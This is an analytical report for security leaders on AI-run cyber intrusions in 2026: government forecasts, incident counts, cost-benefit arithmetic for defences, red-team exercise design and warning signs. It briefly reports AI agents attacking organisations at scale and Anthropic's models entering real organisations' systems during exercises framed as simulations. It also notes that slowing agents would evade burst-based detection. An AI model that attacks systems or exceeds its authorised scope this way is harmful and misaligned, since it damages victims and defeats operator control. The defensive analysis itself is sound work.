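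The NCSC's forecasts use a scale, shared by British intelligence analysts, that assigns each term for likelihood a range of probabilities. The NCSC also used this scale in its previous AI assessment, in May 2025. The table adds one judgement from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* and one from the 2025 assessment, as reported in a blog post by the compliance company ISMS.online.

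| NCSC's judgement | Term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will act as a force multiplier for attackers | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| By 2028, a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| By 2028, China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| By 2028, attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely | 55–75% |
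| A fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack will happen before 2027 (judged in May 2025) | Unlikely | 25–35% |

A human gang could fulfil the ransomware forecast by using malware with an AI component, so the forecast doesn't require an AI-run campaign. It also doesn't imply that any particular operator is likely to be hit. If 1,000 equally exposed organisations ran the country's critical infrastructure and attacks on them were independent, an 85% chance of at least one attack would correspond to an average of 1.9 attacks, or about a one in 530 chance for each organisation.

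It isn't yet clear whether the NCSC's May 2025 forecast was right. The July 2026 attack on Taiwan might count as fully automated, but investigators disagree about how much of the work people did. Even if it counts, events with a 25–35% probability happen fairly often, so the attack would be weak evidence that the NCSC had judged badly.

*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material. Outsiders therefore can't check all of the agency's reasoning, but the NCSC may know of covert campaigns that don't appear in public reports. That is a reason to give its forecasts more weight than a security company's, especially since it doesn't sell security products.

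The NCSC's tone has also become more urgent. On 1 December, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC released a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which concludes that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". An agency can think both that today's attacks are familiar and that future ones may be much harder to stop. A board that quotes only the November review to argue that nothing fundamental has changed leaves out part of the NCSC's view.

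### The case that organisations will slow the effect

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI does. They also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

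Attackers have bottlenecks of the kind their essay describes, though the essay isn't about hacking. A criminal group has to negotiate ransoms and launder the payments, and an intelligence service needs people who can understand stolen documents and act on them. If AI agents broke into ten times as many companies, a gang with one negotiator might collect from only a few more. A patient, covert campaign is also closer to an open-ended task than a quick break-in is, so the chasm would hold agents back most in that kind of campaign.

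This argument applies less well to security, because organisational limits often slow defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where slow clinical trials delay the benefits of AI. In security, slow approvals and old equipment delay the benefits for defenders, while criminals don't need approval. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, and few large companies could adopt a new defensive tool that quickly.

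Defence could still improve enough to limit the damage. Martin reports that the NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the network and can monitor it, change it and define acceptable behaviour on it. The agency adds that this advantage requires direction and investment. The NCSC's Dave Chismon raised doubts about today's defensive agents, but these are compatible with the agency's view, since defenders can have an advantage that most of them aren't yet using.

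The British government's own tests are some evidence that AI can help defenders. Project DROMOS uses leading AI models to look for weaknesses in government networks. The government planned it as a four-week pilot, then expanded it after promising results. The project has found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Staff still have to fix these problems before the networks are safer, and the organisational limits apply to that work.

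Kapoor and colleagues still see a need to prepare despite the bottlenecks. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they want resilience to become central to managing the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Both changed what companies had to invest in for decades, so a board could agree with this whole view and still conclude that AI passes the investment test.

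### What the counts of flaws and attacks show

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, according to Martin. Six months later, that timeline looks right for what agents can do and how many people can use them, but it is much less clear that serious harm has risen as fast.

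The number of known flaws has surged. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Clubic, citing figures from the security company VulnCheck, reported that more than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

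The share of flaws exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total doubled, so on these figures the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. This is still weak evidence about the number of attacks, because attackers might use one flaw against thousands of organisations and another against only one. The surge in the total is also partly good news, because once a company finds and fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the patch.

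Attack counts didn't show a matching rise at first. CrowdStrike's August figures showed only about 4% more intrusions than a year earlier, and Martin wrote on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These reports don't necessarily conflict, because a rise takes time to appear in the figures.

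The NCSC's annual figures stop at 31 August, just before the rise it reported, so they can't settle the question. In the year to that date, it received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. A year earlier, 204 of 429 incidents were nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. If the NCSC used the same categories in both years, the number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, which is evidence against a surge in serious harm before September. But a change in how it rates incidents could also explain the drop.

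These numbers fit the NCSC's view best, because attacks have increased since September but mostly exploit known weaknesses. They also fit the idea that organisational limits slow the effect, at least until the autumn, when free attack frameworks removed some of the attackers' limits. They are hardly a test of the IAPS forecast, because a few successful covert campaigns would do great harm without visibly changing a count of thousands, and investigators might not find them for a year.

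### Two routes to strategic harm

AI-run attacks could do strategic harm through many fast intrusions at once or through one patient, covert campaign. There is good evidence only for the fast intrusions. Attackers have used agents against hundreds of organisations in parallel, and in some cases gained privileged access within three hours.

A fast intrusion is often a routine incident for a single victim. It becomes strategic when many victims depend on each other or on the same supplier. Suppose a manufacturer has 20 critical suppliers, and each has a 5% chance per year of an attack that shuts it down for a week. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least three suppliers are down in the same week is about one in 19,000 per year. If AI doubles each supplier's risk, that chance rises eightfold, but only to about one in 2,400.

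Suppose all 20 use the same IT-management software, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attack reaches them through it. A triple outage caused by that shared weakness is about 190 times as likely as a coincidental one was before the doubling. A board therefore has more reason to worry about attackers who target a common supplier, as Storm-0940 did with ConnectWise, than about a general rise in attacks.

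A rise in routine incidents can also become strategic if it exceeds the capacity of a shared defence. Suppose the incident-response firms that a sector relies on can start ten new cases a week and usually get eight. If AI raises that to twelve, the backlog grows by two cases a week. After ten weeks, a new victim waits two weeks for help, even though attacks have risen by only 50%. A company that assumed help would arrive the next day might then fail the survival test.

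The evidence for the covert route comes almost entirely from human intruders, such as the second intruder at OPM. The NCSC calls China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge Britain faces. No public case or test shows an AI agent staying hidden for even a few weeks, but that is only weak evidence that agents can't.

A board can often decide whether to prepare without knowing if AI agents can yet carry out a months-long theft. If such a theft by a human team would already be disastrous, and someone has a reason to attempt it, the company needs to prepare anyway. Forecasts of what agents will be able to do matter most to a company with valuable secrets that has assumed it was too small or obscure for a skilled team to target.

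### A small firm, a bank and a grid operator

| Test | Small firm | Bank | Grid operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | Yes, if it can't restore its systems quickly | Only in extreme cases, such as payments stopping for days | The company might survive, but the public could suffer serious harm |
| Dependence | Mostly on one or two outside IT providers | Yes: it shares suppliers with other banks | Yes: other services need its power |
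| Investment | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Route that matters most | Fast | Fast, through shared suppliers | Both |

For a small firm, whether the threat is strategic can depend on how long the firm takes to recover. A firm with $150,000 in cash and fixed costs of $30,000 a week runs out of money after five weeks without income. If it needs six weeks to rebuild its systems, a fast AI-run attack threatens its survival. If it can restore them in one week, the same attack costs it a fifth of its cash. In either case, the firm has little reason to study forecasts of covert campaigns unless it has access to a larger customer's network that a spy would want to enter.

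A large bank usually has enough capital and staff to absorb a single fast intrusion. Its harder problem is that the same attack might also stop its competitors, leaving customers and other banks with no alternative. The bank can't remove that risk by securing its own network. It may have to pay for a second supplier or keep an older payment system working, and both are multi-year commitments. The bank is also already valuable enough for human teams to mount patient attacks on it, so capable covert agents would make an existing danger more common.

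A grid operator should treat the threat as strategic now, because states already attack grids. Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, and the NCSC said that 500,000 people could have lost power if it had worked. The NCSC also judges it highly likely that China intends to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China is the state best placed to do so. A state preparing for a future conflict has a good reason to enter a network undetected and wait, so a grid operator can't plan only for attacks that are obvious right away.

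The long life of a grid's equipment also makes the exact date in the IAPS forecast less important. Suppose the operator buys a control system in 2027 and keeps it for 20 years. The system will be exposed to agents that match leading hacking groups for 19 of those years if such agents arrive in 2028, and for 16 if they arrive in 2031. The operator could reasonably leave them out of the specification only if it believed they were decades away.

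## Setting priorities and the signs that should change them

Security leaders can make most decisions about AI-run attacks without an exact forecast. They usually only need to work out how much AI would have to raise the risk for a measure to pay for itself, then judge whether the real increase is likely to be larger.

### The break-even point

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of an intrusion that costs $20 million. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so a control that halves the chance saves $500,000 a year on average. If the control costs $600,000 a year, it isn't worth buying. But if AI raises the chance of an intrusion by 20%, from 5% to 6%, the saving rises to $600,000 and the control breaks even.

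The leader needs to know whether the rise exceeds 20%, but not its exact size, since rises of 30% and 300% lead to the same decision. Published figures don't show whether it does. The 4% rise that CrowdStrike counted in August would be too small, and the NCSC put no number on the "marked rise" since September.

A leader who is unsure how much AI raises the risk should use the probability-weighted average of the possible rises, not the most likely one. If there is a 60% chance that AI adds nothing and a 40% chance that it doubles the risk, the most likely rise is zero but the average is 40%, so the control is worth buying. Buying it when the risk hasn't changed is also the smaller mistake, because that wastes $100,000 a year, while going without it when the risk has doubled costs $400,000.

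The answer depends just as much on how well the control works:

| Control cuts the chance by | Break-even chance of an intrusion | Rise needed from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5% | None |
| 50% | 6% | 20% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 12% | 140% |

If the control reduces risk by 25% instead of the 50% its supplier promises, AI would have to more than double the risk to justify the purchase. The leader may therefore learn more from testing the control than from a better forecast.

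### What expected loss leaves out

A 50% chance of losing $2 million and a 5% chance of losing $20 million have the same expected loss, but only the second could bankrupt a company with $15 million in reserves. If bankruptcy would also destroy $20 million of the business's value, the total loss is $40 million. The chance of loss at which the control breaks even then falls to 3%, and the control is worth buying even if AI has no effect on the risk.

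The calculation also leaves out losses that fall on others. An intrusion might cost customers and suppliers as much as it costs the company, but the company alone pays for the control. It may therefore reject a control that would prevent combined losses greater than its price, unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

Losses can also grow when many organisations are hit at once and have to wait for help. *this week in security* (Whittaker, 2026) listed cyber firms turning away hack victims among its news for the first week of December. If a week's wait added $5 million to the company's loss, the break-even chance would fall to 4.8%, below the 5% the company started with. A company that relies on an outside response firm should check whether its contract guarantees a start time.

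### The measures, in order

The NCSC published advice on 1 December 2026, CISA released *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) the same day, and the FBI followed on 5 December. Most of the advice is familiar, which is an advantage for anyone who distrusts forecasts. Computer Weekly reported that in May the NCSC was already telling organisations to start with the systems they expose to the internet. This was still the NCSC's first priority in December, although AI's hacking ability had improved a great deal since May.

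The table starts with the measures most likely to be worthwhile under any forecast. Those lower down cost more or depend more on the company's circumstances.

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | Main cost | Usual failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less internet exposure | Reconnaissance, initial access | Finding every exposed system; less convenient access | Forgotten systems stay online |
| Faster patching | Initial access | Staff on call, more rushed changes | A patch breaks a service |
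| Removal of exposed credentials | Initial access, lateral movement | Searching files and code, changing software that uses old keys | Staff delete the visible copy but leave the key working |
| Strong identity checks | Initial access, use of stolen passwords | Devices, enrolment and support | An old login method stays switched on |
| Segmentation | Lateral movement | Months of redesign | One shared account crosses every boundary |
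| Tested recovery | Disruption | Storage, spare equipment and rehearsals | An intruder can reach the backups too |
| Control of the company's own agents | Any stage an agent could carry out | Slower automation | Permissions grow as staff add tasks |

**Less internet exposure** comes first because it protects a system even from flaws that nobody has found yet, so it will remain useful if agents become good at finding new ones. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC asks, for anything that stays online, whether the organisation knows it is exposed, maintains it fast enough, detects suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it. The FBI's list of systems to look for includes several that a central IT team may not know about, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and applications that business units built themselves.

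The NCSC suggests moving many systems behind identity checks or a corporate VPN, a gateway that staff must log in to first, but the gateway itself stays exposed. In early October, Whitehouse (2026) highlighted attacks on flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used gateway, in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the newsletter of the agency's chief technology officer. A company that hides 50 systems behind one gateway should patch and monitor that gateway more closely than anything else it owns.

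**Faster patching** works only against known flaws, but nearly all the AI-run attacks seen so far have used those. The NCSC wants patches on exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)". However, rushed changes can cause outages. Whitehouse quotes an August letter in which the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, warns of this risk where testing and recovery can't adapt.

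Whether to rush a patch depends on where the system is. If rushing has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 outage, it costs $1,000 on average. Leaving an internet-facing server unpatched for a week might add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a $20 million intrusion, which costs $10,000 on average. On an internal server, the same delay might add only 0.002 points, or $400, so it makes sense to test the patch first.

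**Removing exposed credentials** takes little effort compared with the damage that one forgotten key can do. In July, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face with credentials that users had left in a public dataset. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials, the keys that programs use to log in to each other, with short-lived tokens that allow only a specific task. Short lifetimes help most against an intruder who stores credentials for later or passes them to another team. They help less against a fast agent, which could issue more than 2,500 commands before a one-hour token expired if it ran one every 1.4 seconds, the median for agents in one Unit 42 campaign. Limiting what the token allows matters more against such an agent.

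**Strong identity checks** make a stolen password much less useful. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which let a person log in with a secret that is stored on a device and can't be typed into a fake website, and multi-factor authentication where passkeys won't work. Privileged and remote accounts should come first. Large organisations can do this. Whitehouse reported that in September the British government was introducing passkeys on a login service with more than 23 million users. CISA also advises organisations to eliminate older login methods. If a company introduces passkeys but still accepts passwords through an old email protocol, attackers can use a stolen password there.

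**Segmentation** limits the damage when the earlier measures fail. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI: managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to assume they will be compromised. In the tests by Balassone and colleagues, segmentation blocked nearly everything the AI attackers tried on the military network. Segmentation ranks fifth here because it takes the longest and is easy to undo by accident. As a smaller first step, CISA suggests giving each public-facing device access only to the internal systems it needs.

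**Tested recovery** can decide whether a company survives an attack that stops its work, though it doesn't help with stolen data. The test has to cover the whole business, because restoring one server doesn't show how long it takes to restore them all. If each server takes four hours and staff can restore ten at once, 200 servers take 80 hours. The FBI advises making the administration pages of backup platforms, among other systems, reachable only from trusted networks, since an intruder who can delete the backups can prevent the recovery.

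**Control of the company's own agents** is last only because its value depends on how many agents the company runs and what they can reach. A firm with two chatbots can deal with this in an afternoon, but one that lets thousands of agents change live systems should put it near the top.

### Where the agencies differ

CISA describes incidents it has responded to, and says the attack frameworks change neither attackers' techniques nor the weaknesses they target. The NCSC's December post responds instead to the Zero Energy test result. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security, or the agency's more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. CISA's account is a better guide to this month's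 attacks than the NCSC's, which is more useful for planning a 2027 budget.

CISA and the FBI also disagree about what to fix first. CISA tells organisations to prioritise the highest-risk vulnerabilities. The FBI says that AI-enabled attacks chain several minor misconfigurations together, so organisations should remove the weaknesses on routes to critical systems "rather than simply working down generic severity lists". For example, a severe flaw on an isolated test server may matter less than three moderate ones that lead from a supplier portal to the customer database. Fixing any one of the three breaks that route. The FBI's approach requires a company to know these routes, and few have mapped them. Until it has, a sensible order is to fix the flaws in all internet-facing systems first, then use automated tests to find the routes inside the network.

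The NCSC is stricter than CISA about old systems. If an internet-facing system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, the NCSC wants a plan to replace or remove it, and tells the owner to assume in the meantime that it may already be compromised. CISA accepts compensating controls, such as extra restrictions on who can connect, where removal isn't feasible. A hospital that can't switch off an old scanner will have to follow CISA's guidance, but it can still monitor the scanner as if an intruder were on it.

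The FBI wants core containment to run automatically, while CISA tells organisations to designate people who may take preapproved, tested actions. A company can do both by automating some actions and leaving others to designated people.

### Testing readiness

An authorised exercise against a company's own defended systems can show how far an intruder would get before its security team stopped them, which no published range can show. Whitehouse quotes the NCSC as calling such simulations among the most effective ways for an organisation to learn how it would fare, while warning that the quality of commercial services varies. Whitehouse reported that in November the agency launched a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme to support Britain's most critical organisations.

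The company needs written permission from the owners of every system involved, including cloud suppliers, and a list of systems that the testers must not touch. A few people should know about the exercise and have the power to stop it, but the analysts on duty should not know. If the testers use AI agents, network controls should confine those agents to the agreed systems. Anthropic's models entered the systems of real organisations during exercises whose instructions described the setting as a simulation.

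Running the exercise twice gives a much fuller picture than running it once. In the fast run, an agent attacks at full speed on a weekend night. In the slow run, the testers take a few actions a day for several weeks, starting from a foothold the company gives them. The foothold saves time and ensures that the exercise tests what happens after a break-in, while a separate test can cover the break-in itself.

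Three measurements matter most:

- **Time to detect** runs from the testers' first action until a person, or a rule the company has approved, treats the activity as an intrusion. An alert that nobody reads doesn't stop the clock.
- **Time to contain** runs from detection until the testers have no working access. They should keep a second foothold in reserve, because defenders who find one way in may miss another, as OPM did.
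- **Stages reached** records how far the testers got, and when. Copying harmless marked files can stand in for theft.

The results might look like this:

| | Fast run, Saturday night | Slow run, four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First alert | 10 minutes | Day 2 |
| Time to detect | 9 hours | Not detected |
| Time to contain | 2 hours | Not contained |
| Furthest stage | Lateral movement | Theft of marked files |

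This company's tools raised an alert early in both runs, so better sensors probably wouldn't have helped much. In the fast run, the company lost nine hours because nobody was reading alerts. Some attacks with ARTEX reached privileged access in under three hours, so an on-call analyst or automatic isolation should come before any other purchase. In the slow run, nobody connected the alert on day 2 with what followed. Linking related events would help, as would threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert. Whitehouse reports that the NCSC recommended threat hunting to boards in November because monitoring can't detect every threat.

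A good pass mark for the exercise is removing the testers before they reach the system the company most needs to protect. Average response times can hide a failure to do this. The exercise should also check whether staff can preserve evidence, such as disk images and memory contents, before they wipe a machine. CISA recommends practising this preservation.

The FBI argues that periodic penetration tests measure resilience only against attacks at human speed, and recommends automated testing as well. A company could run a full exercise each year, with automated tests every month and after any major change to the network. It should rerun any failed test within weeks, while people still remember what they changed.

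### Signs that should change the priorities

New evidence should change a decision only if it moves the risk past a break-even point. Suppose a control is worth its cost only if the risk is at least 6%. If the company's estimate rises from 5% to 5.5%, the decision stays the same, even though the news may be alarming. The company can follow this rule more easily if it writes down in advance what evidence it will look for and what it will do in response.

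| Sign | Position in early December 2026 | Check | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model takes over a hardened range while a SOC responds | No published result | March 2027, then quarterly | Raise: bring forward segmentation and night-time containment |
| Investigators confirm that an agent ran an intrusion for months | Agent-led campaigns of up to 12 days | Quarterly | Raise: keep logs longer and hunt more often |
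| Attackers adopt frameworks built for stealth | The NCSC finds current ones noisy | Quarterly | Raise: rely less on alerts about bursts of activity |
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | None known; the NCSC expects comparable ability during 2027 | June 2027 | Raise: stop counting on AI providers' safeguards |
| Agents often break in through previously unknown flaws | The NCSC had seen no new weaknesses exploited by late November | Quarterly | Raise: shift spending from patching to exposure and segmentation |
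| Leading models keep failing on ranges with ordinary defenders | No published result | December 2027 | Lower: postpone multi-year purchases |
| Britain's count of serious incidents stays flat | 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 | November 2027 | Lower, if the NCSC still counts the same way |

A cyber range result with active defenders would be the most informative of these signs, because the Zero Energy test's largest gap is that it had no response team. One success on one network would still be weak evidence. Expensive work would be worth starting sooner if a model succeeded in most attempts on several networks, against defenders who could isolate machines and reset passwords.

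Stealthier frameworks could do the most to weaken existing defences. CISA advises organisations to look for high-volume bursts of activity, and the FBI's list of warning signs includes accounts created within seconds. Both are good ways to catch ARTEX as most people run it, but an attacker could avoid both by slowing the agent down. A company that failed to detect an exercise run at slow speed has reason to start on this problem before stealthier frameworks appear.

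The absence of a confirmed months-long intrusion will mean little until late 2027 at the earliest, because intrusions can take so long to discover. Attacks may also be hard to classify if people take over a foothold that an agent gained, as in some incidents in the NCSC post that Whitehouse quotes. Such an intrusion could last for months without showing that an agent can stay hidden.

Some news should barely change the priorities. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, by November 2028. A board that has accepted the forecast shouldn't revise its plans much when the first such attack happens. Large outages are also poor evidence by themselves. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the disruption in the United States this autumn to technical faults.

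Signs that lower the priority should affect only the expensive, long-term items. Taking forgotten systems offline and revoking old keys would be worth doing even without AI attackers, because human attackers use those systems and keys too.

### A statement for the board

Boards often hear a test result, a forecast and a guess in the same sentence and can't tell them apart. The Zero Energy result, twelve successes out of twelve, is easy to misuse in this way because it sounds conclusive. The NCSC itself says the result isn't "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

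The size of the problem is unknown. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies AI-assisted attacks had affected. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) mentions one of the few official counts, five confirmed attacks involving AI agents in Switzerland.

For the company in the earlier examples, a statement could read:

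> **Position on 7 December 2026**
>
> British government testers reported on 1 December that an AI model took over a well-secured but undefended test network in all 12 attempts. US and British agencies have confirmed real attacks that used AI agents and exploited familiar weaknesses. In the company's own exercise, staff took nine hours to recognise an intrusion that began on a Saturday night. Based on that result and the rise in attacks since September, the security team judges that AI has probably raised the company's yearly chance of a $20 million intrusion from 5% to more than 6%. Attackers will probably be able to download models as capable as the one tested during 2027. Nobody outside the attackers knows how often AI-run attacks succeed, and no public evidence shows whether an AI agent can stay hidden in a defended network for months. The company can't rule out that an intruder is already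 inside. Management asks for $600,000 a year for night-time detection and containment, which it expects to halve the chance of a $20 million intrusion. The spending is worthwhile if that chance is currently above 6%. Management will repeat the exercise in February and report on 1 March 2027, or sooner if a listed warning sign appears.

Directors should question the inference hardest. If they think AI has raised the risk by only 10%, the statement shows that the spending would cost more than the expected loss it prevents, and they can ask whether the company could survive the loss if it happened. If the February exercise shows that the new cover cuts the chance of that loss by much less than half, they should reconsider the spending even if the threat has grown.
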